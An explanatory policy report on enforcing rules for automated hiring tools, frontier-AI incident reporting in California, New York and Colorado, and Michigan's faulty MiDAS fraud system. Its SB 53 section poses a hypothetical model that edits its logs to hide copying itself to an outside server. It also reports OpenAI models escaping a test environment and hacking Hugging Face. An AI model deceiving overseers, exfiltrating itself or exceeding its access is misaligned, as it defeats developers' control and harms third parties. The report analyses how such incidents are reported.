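New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023, while the EU will not apply its rules on such software until December 2027. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using some automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

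The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also licenses businesses and pursues deceptive sellers, began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. In December 2025, state auditors called the department's enforcement ineffective.

### How an auditor computes an impact ratio

The audit looks for disparate impact, which means that a tool favours one group over another, whether or not anybody intended it to. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool lets through, and divides it by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women. The women's impact ratio is

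30% ÷ 40% = 0.75.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, though the example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

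For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the cut-off the employer uses. In another invented example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 men and 5 women, and at that cut-off the women's ratio is 0.33.

Missing data can also change the result. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 83% of these lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the first example also had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate falls to 30 out of 150, or 20%, and their ratio to 0.5. If all 50 were women whom the tool selected, their rate rises to 53% and they do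 better than the men. Where audits gave the number of applicants with missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is an extreme assumption, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same make-up as the rest.

### From the vendor to the complaint line

| Party | Role under the law | What it lacks |
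|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | None, though it may arrange the audit and supply data | Any legal duty to have its tool audited |
| Employer | Decides whether the law covers its tool, obtains the audit, publishes a summary, notifies candidates | Usually, a view of how the vendor built the tool |
| Private auditor | Calculates the ratios | Any data that the employer or vendor does not hand over |
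| DCWP | Enforces the duties to audit, publish and notify | A list of employers that use these tools |
| 311, the city's general information line | Passes complaints to DCWP | Reliable routing, as the state auditors found |
| Applicant | May complain | Often, any knowledge that a tool was involved |

The law requires employers to obtain an audit, although most employers lease their software. As Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*, a city can regulate employers within its jurisdiction but not developers based elsewhere. Employers are therefore responsible for the testing of products that they usually cannot inspect.

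Auditors need no licence, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. They must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect, and how to interpret it.

The quality of the published audits varies accordingly. An auditor may use invented "test data" if there are too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random number function, so the audit did not measure the hiring tool. Other audits contained selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

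Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This makes sense for a small company, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. In theory, an employer could use a tool in a biased way and still post a good result based almost entirely on other companies' applicants.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

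The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The council did not define that phrase, and DCWP's rule limits it to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two companies lease the same program, which scores applicants out of 100. In choosing whom to interview, one company gives the score 40% of the weight and gives experience and a writing sample 30% each. The law covers this use. The other company weights all three equally, so it needs no audit because the score does not outweigh the other criteria. An applicant rejected by both would have no way of telling which company the law covered.

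*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says employers have "unfettered discretion" over whether the law applies to them. This is close to true in practice, because only the company knows how it weighs the score, and it does not have to tell anyone if it decides it is exempt. The phrase overstates the law, though, because a company that gives the score the most weight has to comply even if its lawyers disagree.

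### Why silence does not prove a violation

Wright and colleagues tested the law in October and November 2023 by having 155 Cornell students look for audits and notices as if they were job seekers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching company websites and job listings. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 employers that had posted audits (5%) and 13 that had posted notices (3%), including 11 that had posted both.

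The students found no audit for the other 373 employers, but those employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use automated tools, or may use them in ways the law doesn't cover. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Employers may also send the notices by post or email, which the students would not have seen because they did not submit applications. But some employers might not have known about the law, or might have paid for an audit and decided to hide it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count compliant employers but not violators.

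Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. The law may have caused that change, which would not show up in a count of audits.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Low ratios appear more common in the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. However, this figure counts audits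 rather than ratios, and an audit may report dozens of ratios, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference between the collections.

An employer can have a rational reason not to publish its audit results. If DCWP finds out, the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of unlawful use would cost up to about $547,000. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could give federal regulators or rejected applicants evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case.

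### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller's office examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe how the auditors interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, placed test calls to 311, and repeated a review that DCWP had done of companies' published audits. (Their own firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

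DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and their number was "extremely low". Wright and colleagues had not heard of any when they published in 2024. DCWP had not looked into why there were so few, but one reason may be that complaints were not getting through. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

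Better routing of complaints would help only people who already have something to report. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for the public, says a complaint should include the name and type of the tool and any notice the applicant received. An employer that illegally sends no notice therefore also withholds the information an applicant needs to complain.

The losses multiply much as they do in Pressman and Wildavsky's long chains of approvals. Suppose, using invented rates, that one rejected applicant in a hundred suspects a breach and one in ten of those phones 311. If a quarter of the calls get through, as in the test, DCWP hears from one rejected applicant in 4,000. Even if every call got through, it would hear from only one in 1,000.

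DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody had proved these violations, and several may have come from one company, so the result does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

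The sample also cannot show how common violations are in the city, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, made by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. These were the employers most visibly trying to comply. The comparison is a better test of DCWP than of employers, because DCWP could read the public documents without a complaint, a subpoena or a tip.

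DCWP could have done this review better with the resources it already had. It had written a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such cases and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither when it decided whether the companies had broken the law.

### The department's reply and the new commissioner

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since an agency that waits for complaints it rarely receives would see little evidence either way. The second is more reasonable, because proactively investigating employers who have posted nothing would take a lot of staff time.

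DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might review some. The Comptroller could criticise DCWP in public, but DCWP could turn down the recommendations that mattered most for finding hidden violations.

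The city changed mayors a month after the audit. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early interests. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) puts consumer fees and subscription traps first. In October Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

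This is promising for Local Law 144, but it is unclear whether DCWP has fined anybody under it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in mid-2025, while Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement as rare. In August 2026, DCWP still said on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its web page where applicants learn how to complain, that it "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

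### Whether more staff would have been enough

DCWP mainly lacked access to information. It could not tell which employers used the tools, and the rule let each employer decide privately whether it did. More staff could not have obtained that information without a way to demand it.

The department's legal authority is stronger than some accounts suggest. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers to investigate, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. Both can be right, because Local Law 144 creates no inspection powers but doesn't make DCWP wait for a complaint, and the city's lawyers can go to court to correct a violation. WilmerHale says DCWP's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, but discusses that power mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law, so an employer might contest its use under Local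 Law 144. DCWP cannot make an employer drop a biased tool, but the law doesn't assign it that task, and it refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

A shortage of staff doesn't obviously explain the missed problems in published audits either. The 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues found came in 44 reports over 16 months, or fewer than three reports a month. One trained analyst with the workbook could probably have read them all. Finding them was harder and took the researchers hundreds of hours, because employers post them in different places on their websites and the city has no central collection.

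DCWP is partly suited to enforcing Local Law 144. It knows how to inspect businesses and take them to court, but it has less experience with statistics or hiring. In February 2026, it announced inspections across the city and compliance notices to more than 270 registered employment agencies, as part of a campaign against agencies that prey on job seekers (DCWP, 2026). Because the agencies are registered, DCWP did not have to wait for complaints. The law also covers employment agencies, so DCWP already has the addresses of some businesses that might be using these tools, but it has no similar list of ordinary employers.

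Extra investigators could write to large employers to ask how they screen applicants, and perhaps follow up with subpoenas. This would surely uncover some violations. But each case would depend on how much weight a company gave a score, and the company could often escape the law by changing that weight. Wright and colleagues would instead apply the law to any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and have employers send their audits to a common repository. DCWP might be able to make part of the first change itself, because the narrow definition comes from its rule.

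## State AI laws in California, New York and Colorado

New York City's consumer department could not tell which employers used automated hiring tools. California can more easily identify the companies that train frontier models, because they are few and well known. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required these companies to report serious AI incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. New York will give similar work to its financial regulator in January 2027. Colorado's law covers automated decisions about people, such as hiring, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

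| | California | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 26-189, which replaced SB 24-205 |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| Who gets incident reports | OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody; companies inform the people affected |
| Who can punish | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general | Attorney general |
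| Money | About $2.8 million proposed for OES and the attorney general in 2026–27 | Fees on large developers | Unclear |

### From a new board to an emergency office

California's legislature first tried to create a new regulator. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have set up a Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board would have issued safety guidance, set standards for compulsory outside audits, and updated the rules on which models the law covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

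The veto is weak evidence that Newsom disliked the idea of a board. In the passages the committee quotes, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, ignored how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to a new agency. But the veto gave the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, good reason to make his next bill look quite different.

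SB 53 creates no board. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that in July 2025 the bill still directed incident reports to the attorney general and let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Amendments of 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted, redirected the reports to OES. By then legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced the attorney general's power over the law's scope with annual advice from the Department of Technology.

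It is unclear why legislators moved the reports, but there are some decent arguments for OES. The law took effect less than four months after the amendments, which is hardly enough time to appoint a board, let alone hire its staff. OES already ran the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's work on cyberattacks, and it is used to handling sensitive information and calling in other agencies at any hour. If an AI model helped someone attack the power grid, OES would have to deal with the results anyway. A company may also speak more freely to an emergency office than to a prosecutor. The federal testing centre was put inside a measurement laboratory partly for the same reason.

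### One incident report, step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A "critical safety incident" is harm from such a catastrophe, a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, a death or injury after the developer loses control of one, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

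Suppose engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use internally has been editing its own activity logs to hide that it copied itself to an outside server. Nobody has been hurt, so the incident must be reported only if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer judges this first, and if it decides that the risk hardly changed, it reports nothing and OES may never hear of the incident.

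An engineer who disagrees can go to the attorney general. SB 53 forbids the developer to retaliate, but this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and legislators removed contractors from it. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES, though they would seldom know about one inside a company.

If the developer decides that the incident counts, it has until 16 March to report it to OES. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident had put lives in imminent danger, the developer would also have had to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, law enforcement may be able to respond faster than OES. The most urgent warnings may go elsewhere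 first, which undercuts the argument that an emergency office is the right choice because it works around the clock.

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must review the developer's report, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and gives OES no power to demand the developer's logs or question its engineers. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but is not required to. OES may also choose whether to forward the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, presumably including the attorney general's department.

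| Body | What it learns | Can it demand more? |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another public safety agency | An imminent danger to life, within 24 hours | Yes, under its ordinary powers |
| OES | The short report, plus regular summaries of risks from internal use | Not under SB 53 |
| Attorney general | Whatever OES or an employee passes on | Yes, in an investigation or lawsuit |
| Legislature | An anonymised annual report, plus any reports that officials forward | It can call OES to a hearing |

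The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report, making misleading statements, or breaking the safety framework that each large developer has to write and publish, but not for the incident itself. In this example, the attorney general would have a case if the developer had promised tamper-proof logs in its framework and never installed them. Finding that out would require the developer's internal records, which the attorney general can demand but OES cannot.

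SB 53's penalties are also small. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

The definition may also leave out incidents that many people would expect companies to report. When two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to tell California only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Legislators narrowed the definition from earlier versions of the bill, so that several kinds of incident count only if they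 cause actual harm.

### The money stayed with the attorney general

Before the bill passed, legislators had a cost estimate for the attorney general's department, the California Department of Justice, but none for OES. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) puts the department's costs at about $2 million a year for eight staff, whose work would include reviewing incident reports. The department said it could not carry out the bill without extra money. The governor's administration later told the Senate that the amendments had come too late for OES's costs to be included.

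To carry out SB 53, the governor's 2026–27 budget requested eight positions and $2.2 million for the department, and two positions and $618,000 for OES, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The department would therefore get about as many staff as it had wanted when it was due to receive incident reports, though it must still read employees' reports and enforce the law. The same agenda lists a separate request of three positions and $668,000 for OES to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations. On 28 May the committee listed both SB 53 requests for approval unchanged.

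This money was for the financial year that began in July 2026, six months after companies had to start reporting. Cal OES opened a reporting channel anyway. By August, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page on its website linked to a secure portal for incident reports and the summaries of internal risks.

Two people may well be enough to read what OES receives. If ten large developers each send a summary every three months, OES will get 40 a year, or fewer than one a week. Noticing what a summary leaves out is harder, because it takes someone who knows how a frontier model behaves in testing, and such people are rare and expensive. According to the budget agenda, the two positions are for setting up the reporting channels. This suggests that OES did not ask for that kind of expert.

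OES has also had trouble with another technical project. It expected to finish modernising California's 911 emergency phone system by 2022, at a cost of $132 million over five years. By March 2026 it had spent $456.6 million since 2019, paused the work after reports of lost and misrouted calls, and moved its target to 2030. An online form is far simpler, so this doesn't mean that incident reports will go missing. But the budget committee's staff also noted that OES's earlier updates had left out or understated serious problems with the phone system, and the legislature will also depend on OES for news about AI incidents.

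California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions, such as "frontier model", still fit. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) considered a request for one permanent position and $360,000 in one-time money for this work. The department said it would miss the deadline without them. It has been collecting comments through an online form (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The department can only advise, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law will not cover those models until the legislature changes it.

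By early December 2026, outsiders had little to examine. OES's first annual report on incidents is also due on 1 January 2027, and as of August, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, listed none as filed. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot tell how many, if any, have been filed. The annual report may not settle much either, because OES must combine and anonymise the incidents, and if there are only one or two, it may have to leave out almost everything. It is also unclear whether the attorney general has taken any action under the law.

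### New York's financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which bring the act much closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can largely write one set of documents for both states, so the laws differ mainly in who reads the documents and what those readers can then do.

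In New York, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers, will read the companies' reports. This is a compromise between California's abandoned board and its use of existing staff, because the office is new but DFS already has lawyers, examiners and a superintendent to run it. DFS has required the companies it supervises to report cyberattacks since 2017, so it has more practice than most regulators at getting large firms to disclose problems, but it has much less experience with frontier models.

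The office will have legal authority that OES lacks. It can write regulations, which may include additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the example of the edited logs, the office might be able to require developers to submit relevant logs with an incident report. OES's one notable rule-making power under SB 53 is to let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting scheme instead of California's.

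The office can also enforce parts of the act itself, while New York's attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. An official who finds a report suspicious may therefore be able to pursue it without persuading another agency to do so. Each enforcer might leave difficult cases to the other, but that risk seems less serious than the problem in California, where the office that receives the reports cannot act on them.

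The way New York funds oversight may matter most. Large developers must file disclosure statements every two years, which will give DFS a list of the companies it has to watch, and they must pay a share of the office's costs. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford. The office also does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for the money. The federal testing centre's budget, by contrast, has stayed flat while its work has grown.

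The companies whose fees fund the office have a reason to complain whenever it tries to expand. But the fees are compulsory and the companies don't decide how the office spends them, so this funding is less worrying than the free services from regulated companies that *Public Functions and Private Resources* warned about.

The office will need the money for experts, because much of what it reviews will be developers' own accounts of their safety work. Legislators in both New York and California had removed a requirement for outside auditors. The act does not apply until January 2027, so DFS had nothing to enforce under it in 2026. It is unclear how many people DFS has hired.

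### Colorado's attorney general

Colorado passed its law before the other two states, but the law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, and it was first due to apply from February 2026, then from 30 June. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) counts three legislative sessions in which lawmakers tried to amend it. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it further; the US Justice Department had moved to join that lawsuit before the rewrite.

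Both versions made the attorney general the only enforcer. This is the cheapest of the three arrangements to set up, because a state attorney general already investigates and sues companies that cheat consumers. The attorney general also has to write detailed rules before the new law takes effect, which left less than eight months for a job that usually involves long consultations. It is unclear how many extra staff the office has for enforcement or rule-writing.

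Colorado's replacement law changes what the attorney general is likely to find out. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the original law required companies to use reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess their systems every year, and notify the attorney general if they discovered that a system discriminated. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, and it seems to drop the duty to notify too. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions about them, explain unfavourable results, let people correct wrong data, and in some cases have a human reconsider the decision.

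These rights should work well for individual mistakes. If software rejects a loan application because it has the applicant's income wrong, the applicant can find the error, correct it and ask for another decision without involving the attorney general. The rights work less well for discrimination, because a woman whose application fails cannot see how often the same software rejects men. The attorney general could compare rejection rates for men and women using the records the law requires a company to keep, but would first need some reason to suspect that company.

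EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that people cannot sue companies that violate these rights. If the attorney general is too busy, or doesn't want to act against a large employer, nobody else can enforce the law. EPIC also objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools.

Colorado's AI law allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation. If a bank failed to explain its decision to 500 rejected applicants, and a court counted each applicant as a separate violation, the bank could owe $10 million. But the attorney general could not have collected anything under either version of the law by December 2026, more than two and a half years after Governor Jared Polis signed the original.

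### What North Carolina's governor could do alone

California, New York and Colorado all acted by statute, but a governor can move faster by giving orders to state agencies. North Carolina is a good example of how much such orders can do. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and studied 49 AI policy documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They looked mainly at the government's own use of AI, such as deciding who gets benefits.

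In September 2025 the governor signed Executive Order No. 24, which told each cabinet agency to set up an AI oversight team and arranged for agencies' high-risk uses of AI to be collected for public review. State policy already required agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people the systems might affect. The governor needed no new law because the agencies already answer to him. An existing office can also easily take on an inventory, while a complaints process with real power needs new staff and a legal basis.

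Only the state legislature, not the governor, can create a right to sue or a public enforcement scheme. The policy that requires agencies to notify people also states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who is not notified has little recourse. Senate Bill 735, in committee since March 2025, would require developers to report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and let the attorney general enforce the requirement. A second bill, which would let victims of deepfakes sue, has not advanced since May 2025.

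The Council published a plan in July 2026 with 25 recommendations, each with a responsible body and a date. The Council can only advise, and as one member put it, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Staff capacity is another constraint, and a member told the researchers that some commitments were timed around it because the people meant to carry them out were already overwhelmed.

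Gaikwad and colleagues worry that inventories and a public plan will make people trust the government's AI before they have any way to challenge it. They present this as a risk that still needs testing, because several of the plan's deadlines fall after their study ended in September 2026 and nine interviews cannot represent a whole state government. Meanwhile, North Carolinians who lose public assistance can appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, and then a court. But claimants who don't know that AI played a part in the decision have little reason to raise it.

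## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and who answered for it

Most of the oversight duties described so far are too new for anyone to have answered for neglecting them. Michigan's automated system for catching unemployment fraud is an older case. The state used it from October 2013 to August 2015 to accuse tens of thousands of people, most of them wrongly, and the main lawsuits did not end until January 2024. The system followed fixed rules written by officials and did not learn from data. But the state bought it from one company and hired another to manage the project, and governments get much of their AI in the same way.

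### How the system found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) belonged to the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which had good reasons to look harder for fraud. Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

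*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared the wages employers reported with what people had told the agency when they claimed benefits, and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two did not match. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used the post. Although MiDAS had no way of judging intent, the agency's "logic trees", the rules built into the system, required a finding of intentional fraud if no answer came. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose.

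MiDAS then billed claimants for the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS began taking their tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages. In May 2015, for example, MiDAS charged Patti Jo Cahoo $7,095 in overpaid benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Her benefits had ended nearly two years earlier, so she had little reason to check her account.

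Some of the mismatches came from the way the agency calculated weekly earnings. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. If the agency had no credible details of when she earned the money, it could spread her wages evenly over all 13 weeks. She would then appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. Khadija Cole alleged that this "income spreading" had happened to her, and the records support her, showing earnings of exactly $733.45 in every week of one quarter.

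Staff could decide a case instead of the program, but they had to apply the same logic trees. In several files, an employee opened the case and MiDAS completed it. One claimant's file shows that the program moved her cases from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan.

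### How many findings were wrong

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
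| Total | 62,784 | About 70% |

The final error rate of 85% is better than the 93% that many accounts give, which comes from an earlier review of just over 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). These figures are for cases, and one person could have several. The usual estimate is that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was evidently much better at detecting overpayments than at distinguishing mistakes from fraud, which mattered a great deal because of the penalties for fraud.

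The lower reversal rate for cases that reached an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, although the cases that MiDAS passed to staff may have been different from the start. Even with an investigator involved, the agency got nearly half of the findings wrong. Investigators were a weak check on the program because they had to follow the same rules.

By February 2019 Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $520 each, and was still looking for roughly 500 others (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). The Associated Press reported that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some who still fail credit checks.

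### What the contracts let the agency see and change

FAST Enterprises, a software company, agreed in August 2011 to adapt its commercial product and configure "almost all aspects of" MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, advised the agency on catching fraud and managed the project. The agency kept control of the logic trees and made the final decisions on the forms.

CSG gave the agency both good and bad advice. It came up with income spreading, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud. But it also recommended having an examiner review the system's decisions and making clear in the questionnaire that people had to answer it. The agency did neither. The review CSG proposed slightly favored the system, because an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval.

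The contracts gave the agency nearly full access and control. The companies' employees worked alongside state employees, used state email addresses, and reported to a state manager, Clayton Tierney. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, received updates every week or two and could approve any change. When her staff told her in August 2015 that the system was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic decisions switched off.

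The agency therefore had the legal authority and access it needed, but it seems to have had nobody whose job was to check whether the findings were right. CSG's contract called for "independent oversight" only of whatever was critical to delivering the project on time. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody listened. He also testified that he had not personally checked whether certain forms were legally sufficient, and he later drafted a letter to the US Department of Labor defending automatic decisions.

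That department oversees state unemployment programmes and had the authority to object. In September 2015 one of its administrators told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, and in November the department formally found that the practice broke federal rules. By then the agency had already stopped, after letting MiDAS make fraud decisions for almost two years. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

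### The suit against the state

Claimants first sued agency officials in federal court in *Zynda v. Arwood*. Under the settlement, the state suspended collections and reviewed its fraud findings. That review probably did more for most claimants than the longer lawsuits did.

Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency itself in state court in 2015. The agency had told Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund before resolving the protest. In September 2015 it admitted that he owed nothing and returned the money.

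The suit then spent seven years on preliminary questions. An appeals court threw it out in 2017, ruling that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived most of it in 2019, holding that the six-month time limit ran from the day the state took someone's money. The agency next argued that people could not sue it for damages over a breach of the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Until then, the claimants had not known whether they could win such damages, because the court had never specifically held that they were available.

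The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The money went to about 3,200 people, roughly one in twelve of those the state had wrongly accused, and averaged about $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

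### The suit against the contractors and officials

In March 2017, Cahoo and four other claimants sued three contractors and 19 members of the agency's staff in federal court over their roles in the system.

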